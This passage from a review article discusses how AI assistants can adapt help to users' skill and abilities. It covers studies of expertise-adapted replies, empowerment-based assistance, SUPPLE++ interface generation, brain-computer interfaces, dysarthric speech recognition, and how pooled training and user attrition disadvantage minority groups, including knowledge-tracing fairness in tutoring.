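| Participants | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 4 intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| 4 experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| All 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

One question out of eight is worth 12.5 points, so each group's average score changed by less than one question. With 13 people, changes that small could easily be due to chance.

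The effect on workload was mixed too. Participants reported slightly less effort and time pressure with the adapted assistant, but mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31 and frustration from 3.69 to 3.84. They also found the adapted replies slightly harder to understand. Li and colleagues suspect that the novices' replies were too long and arrived too slowly for someone working under a time limit. When four of the novices later compared replies to their own questions without a time limit, they preferred the adapted ones about four times out of five. So the best reply for a novice depended on her deadline as well as her knowledge, but the assistant had adapted only to her knowledge.

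Guessing users' skill from their questions would have made things worse. Novices' questions were longer than experts', averaging 20 words against 11, and contained more jargon, because novices often pasted in the exam question despite being asked not to. A language model rated the novices' questions as more expert than the experts' questions. An assistant that relied on this estimate would have given novices brief, technical answers.

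### Keeping options open without guessing the goal

All these methods can fail if the estimate is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that doesn't estimate the person's goal. It tries to increase the number of things she could do next and leaves the choice to her. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so the robot opens only the fourth door and one of the two that share a destination.

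The quantity it increases is called empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s),

where s is the current state, A is a sequence of the person's possible actions, and S is the state they lead to. I is mutual information, meaning how much the choice of actions determines the outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens by chance, E is just the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, and opening a door to four more raises it to 3. The assistant's reward is then

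R = R₀ + c × E,

where R₀ covers general aims, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a grid world, where the assistant can move the heavy blocks that surround a simulated person. The table shows the results across 100 trials with random goals when the person starts in the centre.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Steps when successful |
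|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short and correct list of goals. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block with nowhere useful to go, so the assistant saw no more moves that could reveal its mistake. Empowerment never left the person stuck, but they needed nearly twice as many steps as with good goal inference. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, which seems sensible, since having more options would help a person who has stopped next to a block.

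They also tried a simplified version with people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using a few thrusters. The assistant learned to keep the craft steady, and players landed successfully more often.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment doesn't need to know the user's goal, but it still needs to know what the user can do and which options the user knows about. The assistant in the grid world assumes that the person can step onto any free square next to her. If it made the same assumption about someone who can't climb stairs, it might clear a staircase and count every room upstairs as a gain. The formula also counts options that the user doesn't know about. A spreadsheet that shows every menu offers a beginner pivot tables, which raises his calculated empowerment, but he will still add up the months by hand.

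### Which mistake costs more

The chess experiments allow a direct comparison between treating a strong partner as weak and treating a weak one as strong. In both games, Hamade and colleagues built one version of each of their three seniors for the weak Maia and another for a stronger Maia, then swapped the juniors. Three of the six seniors built for the weak junior lost to Leela's team when paired with the strong one, while none of the six built for the strong junior lost when paired with the weak one. Compared with a senior built for the right junior, the wrong senior lowered results by an average of 9 percentage points for the strong junior and just under 5 for the weak one.

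The researchers think seniors built for the weak junior take risks to set traps, which backfire against opponents who don't fall for them. If so, the difference might shrink for an assistant with no opponent. However, the Copilot conversations show a similar difference, with satisfaction falling when replies were below the user's level but not when they were above it.

An assistant can assume one skill level when inferring a person's goal and another when deciding how to help her. It can treat her actions as weak evidence of what she wants, as it would for a beginner, and still write its answer for an expert. The previous point therefore doesn't have to contradict the earlier finding that assuming too little skill is the safer mistake when inferring a goal.

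Whether it should depends on the mix of users and the cost of each mistake. Suppose an assistant has to choose one level for everyone, and only novices and experts matter. Writing for experts is the better choice if

share of experts × cost of talking down to one > share of novices × cost of losing one.

In the Copilot data, about 64% of users were novices and 7% were proficient or expert, so pitching answers at experts by default would make sense only if talking down to an expert did more than nine times as much harm as losing a novice. Judging by the satisfaction scores, it might, because novices seemed to lose nothing from expert-level answers. It wouldn't if many novices were going along with answers they couldn't use.

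The balance also depends on how easily people can recover from the wrong level of help. An expert can skip a beginner's explanation, and a beginner who gets an expert's explanation can ask for a simpler one if she realises that she has missed something. A wheelchair driver may not have time to refuse help or ask for more. An unskilled driver who gets too little help can hit a wall, while too much help slows a skilled driver down.

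### Automatic adaptation or a control the user sets

Li and colleagues conclude that users should be able to adjust the replies themselves, for instance with a switch for length. That would have suited their novices, who generally wanted long explanations but not when they had only ten minutes. The assistant couldn't have inferred that time limit from even an accurate estimate of their expertise. Li and colleagues didn't test such a switch, though, and the nearest evidence is from the ExPerT study, where self-ratings worked about as well as the system's estimates.

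A setting also has drawbacks, because the user has to find it, know what to ask for, and remember to change it when she moves from a subject she knows to one she doesn't. This takes some AI fluency, so the people whom automatic adaptation serves worst may not be the ones who benefit most from a setting. For someone who operates a device with a single switch, each adjustment also uses up input that she needs for the task.

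An assistant can start from its own estimate of the user's skill, show it, and let the user overrule it. ExPerT hides its estimate, so an expert it takes for a novice cannot correct the mistake.

Any test of these designs needs a comparison group that uses an unadapted assistant for just as long. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from language models, repeated use changed how useful people found the model more than personalisation did. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake the effect of growing familiarity for the benefit of a well-chosen level of help.

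## What accessibility research shows about adapting to ability

Accessibility researchers often measure a user's abilities directly, instead of guessing them or asking her to choose a setting. The user does some short tasks, and the system adapts to how she did them.

### Ability instead of category

Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues call this approach ability-based design. The designer finds out what a person can do and fits the system to that, regardless of diagnosis. Mitchell and Wobbrock (2024), in *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design*, contrast this with medicine, where clinicians compare a patient's measurements with a normal range to reach a diagnosis, whereas a computer can respond to the measurements directly. They also complain that ability-based design still had no satisfactory definition of "ability" after more than a dozen years. Their framework describes ability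 by user, context and task together, so one score per person isn't enough. For example, a weak grip affects someone's ability to drag a mouse but not to give a voice command.

### How SUPPLE++ designs a screen for one person

*Automatically Generating User Interfaces Adapted to Users' Motor And Vision Capabilities* (Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld, 2007) describes SUPPLE++, a program that works out which screen layout a particular person can use fastest, given how they move.

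The program starts with a one-time test, in which the user clicks targets of different sizes, at different distances and in 16 directions. Eight people each made 387 to 572 of these movements, which took 20 to 40 minutes. Their devices included mice, a trackball, an eye tracker and a voice-controlled joystick. The test also covers dragging and repeated clicking. If someone can't drag, the program treats dragging as extremely slow, so its search avoids it.

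The program then models how long each movement takes. The standard model is Fitts' law:

time = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1),

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are fitted to the user. This worked badly for the person with the eye tracker. Distance hardly affected her, while small targets slowed her greatly, and Fitts' law explained only 14% of the variation in her times. It would also recommend the same change for everyone. If distances grow in step with the targets, so that D = cW + d, the logarithm becomes log₂(c + 1 + d/W), which always falls as W rises. Bigger targets would then be better for every user until the screen ran out of room.

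SUPPLE++ chooses a formula for each person to predict how long their pointing movements take. It tries all 127 combinations of seven possible terms, including target distance (D), target width (W), 1/W and the Fitts term, and keeps the simplest one whose accuracy on held-back movements is within 1% of the best. For the six people with impairments or unusual devices, this raised the average share of variation explained from 51% to 71%. For the two typical users, the share rose only from 79% to 85%, because the standard model already suited them.

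Finally, the program searches for the layout with the lowest expected time, counting both moving between controls and operating them. A number might appear as a slider or a list, and groups of controls might sit side by side or behind tabs. For each unfinished layout, the program computes the least time any completed version could take, assuming the shortest distances and largest targets possible. If that time is already worse than the best layout found so far, the program drops the unfinished layout and every version that could be built from it. This reduced one search from over five hours to 3.6 seconds, though the hardest search took 20.6 minutes.

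In a pilot with five of the eight people, the personalised layouts took an average of 20% less time to use than layouts based on stated preferences. That average leaves out the eye-tracker user, who couldn't operate the comparison layout because it required dragging.

The pilot is weaker evidence that people need their own layouts. In eight of the ten comparisons, participants also tried layouts made for someone else. Someone else's layout was fastest four times, the participant's own three times, and the preference-based one once. The eye-tracker user took 17% and 23% longer with her own layouts than with those made for a mouse user with muscular dystrophy, although she preferred her own. Gajos and colleagues think this was mainly because their model counted the time to operate a list but not the time to check which item was showing.

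The team's larger study, published in 2008, had stronger results. Eleven people with motor impairments were 26.4% faster and made 73% fewer errors with SUPPLE++ layouts than with the baseline ones. Six able-bodied people also took part. According to *For your eyes only* (2008), a University of Washington news release, the system closed 62% of the performance gap between the two groups. If the 26.4% and 62% figures both describe average task time, and the able-bodied times come from the baseline layouts, then people with impairments went from taking about 1.7 times as long as able-bodied people to about 1.3 times.

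### Opposite needs under one label

Two participants in that study needed opposite layouts. A man with severe cerebral palsy moved a trackball with his chin, quickly but with spasms. His layout had large targets and expanded lists that needed little scrolling. A woman with muscular dystrophy used both hands to move a mouse, precisely but slowly and with great effort. Her layout had small, closely packed buttons.

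An assistant that knew only that both users were "motor-impaired" might enlarge everything, which would help him but make her move further. Estimating β wouldn't solve this, because her accurate clicks would make her look like an expert who needs no help.

Findlater and Zhang (2020) show in *Input Accessibility* that age and impairment labels predict individual performance poorly. They collected mouse and touchscreen data from 735 people and analysed 318 mouse users aged 18 to 83, of whom 170 reported a motor impairment. On average, older people and people with impairments were slower. But the fastest tenth included people as old as 62 and some with impairments, while five people in the slowest tenth reported no impairment.

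Older participants made no more errors than younger ones in most tasks, apparently because they traded speed for accuracy. An assistant that measured only speed would underestimate their ability. But most of the impairments in the dataset were mild or moderate, so a label may be more informative about people with severe impairments.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) lets someone control a device through brain activity. It is the clearest case of low legibility. In a common design, the user imagines moving a hand or foot, electrodes on her scalp record the change in her brain rhythms, and a program called a decoder infers which movement she imagined. With two options, random guessing would be 50% accurate, and researchers often treat 70% accuracy as the minimum for practical use.

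In *Machine-Learning Based Co-adaptive Calibration*, Vidaurre, Sannelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% to 30% of users can't control a brain-computer interface. They tried to help some of these people by letting user and decoder learn together. Five of their 11 participants had failed before. Two of the five had a decoder that worked on calibration recordings but not in live use, and no decoder had worked at all for the other three.

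Each person spent about two hours steering a cross on a screen with imagined movements:

1. In runs 1 to 3, everyone began with a general decoder. The system knew which direction it had asked for, so it could correct the decoder after every attempt.
2. In runs 4 to 6, the system switched to the frequencies and scalp positions that best distinguished this person's imagined movements, and kept retraining.
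3. In runs 7 and 8, it stopped using the correct answers and adjusted only for drift in the signal. These runs therefore give the fairest measure of control.

| Earlier result | People | Runs 1–3 | Runs 4–6 | Runs 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good control | 6 | 82.3% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Decoder failed in live use | 2 | 55.5% | 82.3% | 87.5% |
| No working decoder | 3 | 56.9% | 72.7% | 74.9% |

(One of the six people in the top row was new to BCIs and joined that group because of how well he or she did.)

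These differences greatly affect how long a choice takes. Suppose the user in the two-goal example signals her choice through a BCI, and the assistant waits until it is 85% sure. If the decoder is right 87.5% of the time, one attempt is enough. At 75% she needs about three attempts on average, and at 56% she needs about 50. Each attempt in this experiment took at least four seconds, so at 56% a single choice would take her over three minutes on average.

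The researchers had built the general decoder from 48 earlier users who all scored above 70%, so it had learned nothing from people like the five who had failed. The improvement came partly from better decoding, but these five users' brain signals also seem to have become clearer. When the researchers ran the simple method from the first three runs on the later recordings, it worked better for them than it had before. The study had no comparison group that practised for as long with a fixed decoder, so it can't show how much the adaptation added to ordinary practice.

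Researchers often call the failure to control a BCI "BCI illiteracy". Critics argue that the concept is scientifically weak and rests on the false assumption that something in the user's body or brain prevents good control. The experiment supports them, since the same people failed with one system and succeeded with another. But the three people for whom no decoder had worked still finished 19 percentage points behind the top group, so differences between users may matter too.

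The size of the problem also depends on where researchers set the pass mark. *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users* cites rates of "illiteracy" from 6.7% to over 50%. In one group of 99 people that it describes, 93% scored above 60% but only 20% scored above 80%, so raising the pass mark from 60% to 80% would raise the group's illiteracy rate from 7% to 80%.

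Recent work mostly repeats the old estimate. *Motor Imagery and Motor Execution*, a review, puts 15% to 30% of new users below 70% accuracy. It also gives an example in which accuracy dropped from 79.8% on calibration recordings to 69.5% in live use, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. In *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain*, all seven patients passed 70%, one of them on a second attempt. This is weak evidence of progress, because even with a true failure rate of 15% to 30%, seven people in a row would pass on their first try between 8% and 32% of the time.

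Some papers also still attribute the failure to the user. *NeuroPath* (2026) attributes BCI illiteracy to an "inherent inability of certain users", and *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs* describes people whose brain signals no decoder could read, however much they trained. The co-adaptive results give reason to doubt that conclusion when it is based on only a few failed sessions.

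### Recognising atypical speech

Speech shows even more clearly that whether a person is understood depends on the listener. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, has dysarthria, which means that poor muscle control makes his speech hard to understand. Strangers struggle to follow him, but his family don't. When his colleague Fernando Lobo met him over 25 years ago, he relied on one of Condado's classmates to interpret, but Lobo now understands him almost perfectly.

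In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on a few hundred recordings of Condado's voice, then tested it on 100 new ones. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, fell from 30% to 12%.

Off-the-shelf speech recognisers make far more errors when dysarthria is more severe. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025. The best word error rates were 0.9% for mild dysarthria, 17.7% for moderate and 51.8% for severe. The test included only eight speakers, and newer models may do better. Here too, speakers with the same label differed widely, as two in the "severe" group had average error rates of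 49% and 78%.

Alsayegh and Masood also found that describing the speech in the prompt as dysarthric and possibly slurred cut GPT-4o's error rate for severe dysarthria from 60% to 53%. But a short prompt that just asked for a word-for-word English transcript worked about as well. The main benefit was that the model stopped switching to other languages, so the description of the speech seems to have added little.

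Training on many people with atypical speech helps more. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, and from people who have had a stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to recognise the speech of new speakers after training on these recordings. The best recogniser not trained on them had a word error rate of 17.8%, and the winning entry had 8.1%.

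The top five entries lowered the average error rate more for speakers with ALS (from 16.9% to 7.4%) than for those with Parkinson's disease (from 17.1% to 10.1%), even though about three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the speakers with ALS may have varied less. There were too few test speakers with the other three conditions to analyse those conditions separately.

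The project's second competition had a different mix of speakers (only 13 of 193 had Parkinson's), so its error rates aren't comparable with those from 2025. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) achieved a word error rate of 11.7% in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, against 21.5% for the official baseline. They also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly an untrained recogniser, Whisper, transcribed their speech, then compared a different recogniser's errors before and after training. The table gives the share of wrong characters on sentences outside the training data.

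| Difficulty for Whisper | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people whose speech was hardest to recognise gained the most, but they still faced about 16 times as many errors as the mild group. Tests can also overstate the benefit of training when they reuse sentences from the training data. The error rate for new speakers was 2.6% on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 6.4% on new sentences.

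A low error rate doesn't guarantee that an assistant will infer the right goal. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with one wrong word out of five. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has twice the word error rate but keeps the meaning.

*STEAMROLLER* (2026) distinguishes blocks, drawn-out sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections in stammered speech, each of which causes different problems for speech recognisers. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that training Whisper on artificially stammered speech reduced its errors on both stammered and fluent speech. Adding fluent recordings to the training made the results on stammered speech worse.

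### One disabled user in a robot study

The speech competitions involved hundreds of people with disabilities. Evidence on assistive robots, such as the robot arm in *SARI*, is much more limited. The arm learns tasks from a person's joystick commands. It takes over part of the work when the person's movements resemble a task it has learned, and hands back control when they don't.

In the first study, ten non-disabled people taught the arm to open a drawer. After six repetitions, they needed significantly less effort than when steering alone. The researchers also demonstrated a conventional goal-inferring arm whose only possible goals were a notepad and a roll of tape. It treated a reach for the drawer as a reach for the notepad and pulled toward the notepad until neither it nor the user could make progress. Ten other non-disabled people tried SARI on kitchen tasks, and nine preferred it to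 the alternatives.

Only one disabled person took part, in a third study. This participant uses a robot arm every day and operated SARI's arm over a video link for an hour. The six demonstrations covered two tasks and three methods, which suggests one attempt at each combination. SARI reduced the share of time the participant spent steering.

However, the arm had learned both tasks from experts' demonstrations, so the session didn't test whether it could learn from a disabled user's own movements. The session also didn't include an unfamiliar task, where SARI would have handed back control. Handing back control is sensible when the system is uncertain, but it leaves the most work to people who find steering exhausting.

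### What calibration adds and what it costs

During calibration, the system assigns the person a goal, whereas in ordinary use it has to infer her goal from her actions and may get it wrong. SUPPLE++ shows which target to click, a speech recorder shows the sentence to read, and the brain-computer interface shows which way to steer. Because the goal is known, the system can treat mistakes as evidence about the person's abilities or device.

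Silent inference requires no effort from the user, but its signals may be weakest for the people who need help most. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people controlled a robot arm. Both groups tended to move the arm less smoothly and switch control modes more often when they found a task hard. But difficulty correlated less strongly with both signals in the injured group (−0.47 versus −0.65 for smoothness, and 0.26 versus 0.49 for mode switches). The injured group was also 18 years older on average, so injury may not explain the whole difference.

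Calibration takes the most effort from users who can least spare it. The SUPPLE test took about 20 minutes for an able-bodied person but up to 90 for someone with a motor disability. If the new layout cuts the time for every task by 26.4%, a user who spent 90 minutes on the test recovers that time after completing tasks that would have taken about six hours with the old layout.

Adapting to a user's speech can demand far more from them. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, trained Whisper for one German speaker with dysarthria, who read fairy tales aloud at home. With 1.4 hours of recordings, the word error rate on other fairy-tale passages fell from 128% to 16%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add words.) On speech recorded in everyday use, the rate was still 38%. Lowering it to 16% took 22.5 hours of recordings,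 and lowering it to 8% took all of the roughly 90 hours of reading. The speaker needed long breaks and said that recording would have been impossible anywhere but at home.

A single calibration session can also miss changes in ability. One trackball user in the SUPPLE++ pilot often worked quickly with small targets, but small targets tired him sooner and he had to take longer breaks. A layout chosen only for speed might work for him at first but tire him over a long session.

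Some designs reduce the effort. Xiao, Peng and Zhang (2025) found in *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* that training on several dysarthric speakers together worked better than training on one alone, lowering word error rates by up to 13.15%. Each new user might then need to record less. Huber and colleagues built an app that let their speaker correct transcripts during everyday conversations, which added 8.8 hours of training data. This avoids separate recording sessions, but editing text can be hard for someone with limited hand control.

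An assistant can make some adjustments based on the input device, without testing the user or guessing about her abilities. In the robot-arm study, the device was the main influence on how often people issued commands, how smooth those commands were and how often people switched modes. Injured and uninjured people differed little on these measures. An assistant can usually detect which device is connected, so it can expect sparse commands from a sip-and-puff switch before the user starts.

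## Why training on everyone favours the majority

Calibration fits an assistant to one person. Developers more often train a single assistant on data from many users to minimize its average error. This counts every user equally, but people with unusual needs can get much worse help than everyone else.

### The best compromise on average

Suppose an assistant can set its help anywhere between 0 (a bare answer) and 1 (every step explained). Level 1 suits 90% of users best, and level 0 suits the other 10%. A user's loss is the square of the distance between the level she gets and the level that suits her. If everyone has to get the same level x, the average loss is

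0.9 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x²,

which is smallest at x = 0.9. Each majority user then loses 0.01 and each minority user loses 0.81. The majority is nine times as large, and its members do 81 times better. Squared loss is fairly kind to small groups, because it makes large errors count heavily. If the loss were just the distance, the best single level would be 1, the worst possible level for the minority.

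Now suppose the assistant detects a cue, such as technical vocabulary, in 70% of minority users and 10% of majority users. Out of 100 users, it flags 7 from the minority and 9 from the majority. A flagged user has a 44% chance of belonging to the minority, so the level that minimizes her expected loss is 0.56. For an unflagged user, that level is 0.96.

With the cue, the minority's average loss falls only to 0.50, while the majority's rises to 0.02. The assistant's estimates are well calibrated, since 44% of the users it flags belong to the minority. But the cue is only seven times as common in the minority, and the majority is nine times as large, so a flagged user is still more likely to belong to the majority. For minority users without the cue, the loss rises from 0.81 to 0.93 because the assistant is now more confident that they want every step explained.

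### When dissatisfied users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when users can leave and the developer retrains on whoever remains. In their model, each group changes from one round to the next as follows:

next number of users = current number × share who stay + newcomers.

The share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. A simple version sets it at 1 − loss.

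If 100 people use the assistant that gives everyone level 0.9 and nobody new joins, on average 89.1 of the 90 majority users stay, but only 1.9 of the 10 minority users do. The minority's share drops from 10% to 2.1%. The best single level for the remaining users is 0.98, which raises the minority's loss from 0.81 to 0.96. The average loss across users falls from 0.09 to 0.02, so a developer who watched only the average would think the assistant had improved.

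The cue slows this process, leaving the minority with 5.4% of users after one round. Newcomers slow it too. If 90 majority and 10 minority users join every round, the minority's share is 6.2% after the first round and 4.1% after the second. The share keeps falling because hardly anyone in the majority leaves.

The gap can also open between groups of equal size. With a 50–50 split, the best single level is 0.5, and both groups lose 0.25. If equal numbers of newcomers join each round, the two groups can stay equal, but if either gets slightly ahead, its lead grows by about a quarter each round. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two equal groups. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds the training data contained almost nobody from the other group.

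*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same risk for speech recognisers that drive away non-native speakers. It points out that developers may find the problem hard to detect because they no longer receive data from the people who left. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a milder form, in which users who get poor recommendations generate less data and so get even worse ones. This feedback loop should be weaker where people can't easily leave, as with a wheelchair or software that a school requires, but those users have to put up with the bad help.

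### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. She only chooses the size of the smallest group she wants to protect, such as 10% of users. Training then minimises the highest average loss across all mixes of the same users within a set distance of the real mix. That distance is large enough to include a mix made up entirely of any group of the chosen size, so no such group's average loss can exceed this maximum.

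In practice, the developer minimises the average of max(loss − η, 0)², where η is a cut-off she tunes. Users whose loss is below η don't affect training, while those whose loss is far above it affect it strongly.

The table compares this approach with average training in the help-level example.

| How the assistant chooses the level | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
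| Lowest average, one level | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Lowest average, using the cue | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Worst case, group labels unknown | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst case, group labels known in training, using the cue | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Without group labels, worst-case training gives everyone level 0.5, even if the cue is available. The distance that Hashimoto and colleagues prescribe for a 10% minority is so large that it protects any set of users above about 1.2% of the total. Such sets include the 3% of users who are in the minority but lack the cue, and the 9% who are in the majority but have it. Moving away from 0.5 for either users with the cue or users without it would raise the loss of one of these sets. A developer with group labels could protect only the two real groups, by giving users with the cue level 0.10 and those without it level 0.71.

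The method therefore works best when people in the same group have similar losses. It also handles bad data poorly, since a few nonsensical or malicious users can look like a minority whom the assistant serves badly.

If training keeps the worst-case loss low enough, no group's share falls below the chosen minimum over time, though Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to check in practice. In their simulated classifier, worst-case training held accuracy at about 80%, while the losing group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of average training.

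They also tested autocomplete systems with 1,000 online workers, who copied out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. With worst-case training, median satisfaction among those copying African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. The other group's figures fell only slightly. However, the researchers assigned the tweets, and the workers only said whether they would stay. The researchers simulated the later rounds from those answers.

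The average can worsen much more, as in the example, where it rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Hashimoto and colleagues connect their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. The objection to Rawls also applies to their approach, which is that it is too cautious because it can accept large losses for many people to spare a few.

### Equalising the wrong thing

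A developer might instead require the assistant to treat groups equally in some respect. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that this can make a group shrink faster. They consider a classifier that can use a different cut-off score for each of two groups. With no fairness rule, each group gets the cut-off that produces the fewest errors for it. If a rule requires both groups to have the same cut-off, acceptance rate or false-positive rate, neither cut-off can be chosen independently, and minimising the average error favours whichever group has more weight in the data.

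If people leave because of errors, the other group shrinks and counts for less in training, so the next pair of cut-offs suits it even less. In simulations, a group could dwindle to a small share of users even when most newcomers joined it. Requiring equal error rates prevented this, because the same proportion of each group then left.

Giving everyone level 0.9 is the same mistake, because it equalises the amount of help when users leave because the help doesn't suit them. Equal losses would keep the groups in proportion only if loss is the reason people leave. Someone may also quit because the assistant is slow or its explanations feel condescending, and a developer who doesn't know this could equalise the wrong quantity again.

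### Tutoring software and the pace of learning

Researchers have studied pooled training of this kind in tutoring software, which has to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. The usual method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. It uses four probabilities: that she knew the skill at the start, that she learns it from one exercise, that she guesses correctly without knowing it, and that she answers wrongly despite knowing it. After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that she knows the skill, then raises it slightly because she may have learned from the exercise. Once the probability passes a threshold, usually 95%, the program moves on.

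Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning from each exercise, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. When they fitted one model to equal numbers of both, it estimated the chance at 9.6%. Because this is too high for slow learners, the program moves them on after four correct answers in a row, whereas it would require five if the model were fitted to slow learners alone.

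The table shows how many students had not learned the skill when practice ended, and how many unnecessary exercises the others did.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow: not learned | Fast: not learned | Slow: extra exercises | Fast: extra exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The right model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
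| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Neither group is a minority here, and the pooled model is wrong about both. But the fast learners only waste some time, while some of the slow learners move on without the skill. The pooled model still does far better than giving everyone the same number of exercises, which would require about 46 unnecessary exercises per student to make the gap between the groups as small.

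Doroudi and Brunskill's second kind of error is a wrong assumption about how people learn. They simulated students who improved a little with each exercise, then tutored them with knowledge tracing, which assumes that learning happens all at once. When the program classed the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. With a separate model fitted to each group, the chances were 45% and 56%, so the gap stayed at 11 points. The fitted models put the chance that a student who had mastered the skill would still answer wrongly at more than 40%, so they treated many mistakes by half-trained students as carelessness. A program that assumed gradual learning brought both groups to about 96%.

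So even an assistant that knows exactly which group a user belongs to can serve the groups unequally if its model of them has the wrong form. Some evidence from real students also supports this. Doroudi and Brunskill recount that Corbett and Anderson, who introduced knowledge tracing, later adjusted it to each student's error rate. Weaker students still scored lower on the final test, although the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

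### Equal predictions, unequal teaching

Testing whether a tutoring program predicts two groups' answers equally well can miss a large difference in how much they learn. In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) simulated two groups learning 20 skills and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a question the student gets right above one she gets wrong. One model scored 0.672 for the first group and 0.673 for the second. When it decided how much practice to give, the first group learned 28.7% of the skills and the second learned 74.7%.

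That model stopped after about 60 exercises for both groups. With the correct model for each group, both learned about 96% of the skills, but the first group needed 308 exercises and the second needed 105. But the correct models had AUC scores of 0.739 and 0.671, so a developer who wanted equal scores would have rejected them. AUC measures only how well a model ranks questions, whereas the decision to stop depends on the probabilities it assigns.

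Tschiatschek and colleagues address this problem by estimating each student's learning rate during tutoring. Their program starts by treating the slow and fast models from Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations as equally likely, then updates those probabilities after every answer. Over 20 skills, slow and fast learners both mastered 96.7%. With the pooled model, slow learners mastered 94.5% and fast learners 99.7%, and the fast learners had to do 170 exercises instead of 120.

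With only one skill to teach, the new program did no better than the pooled model for slow learners, because it had too little time to infer how they learned. It also assumes that a student learns every skill at the same rate, so it might move someone who is quick at algebra but slow at geometry through geometry too quickly. But it worked fairly well for simulated students whose learning rate lay between the two rates it models, teaching them 94% of the 20 skills.

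### Students who struggle with reading

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues looked for such gaps in two years of records from 8,549 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutor. An existing program had estimated the students' reading ability from their first few interactions with MATHia. The researchers compared roughly the quarter of students with the lowest estimates in each year with the rest.

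In the first year, the weaker readers got 68.7% of answers right on the first attempt, while knowledge tracing predicted 70.8%. The other students got 77.6% right, against a prediction of 75.2%. These small errors fit the pattern that Corbett and Anderson described, in which the model overestimates weaker students and underestimates stronger ones. The errors were similar in size for both groups, so comparing size alone would not have revealed the problem.

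Differences on individual skills were much larger. On one skill that involved applying exponents, predicted mastery was 26 percentage points lower for weaker readers. Stinar and colleagues count 36 of the 50 skills as biased against weaker readers because the model predicted lower mastery for them. Weaker readers did get fewer answers right, so lower predictions alone don't show an error. But on 34 skills, the predictions also tended to be lower for weaker readers than for other students with the same actual result. In a tutor, such an error would probably lead to unnecessary practice, the opposite of the harm to Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners.

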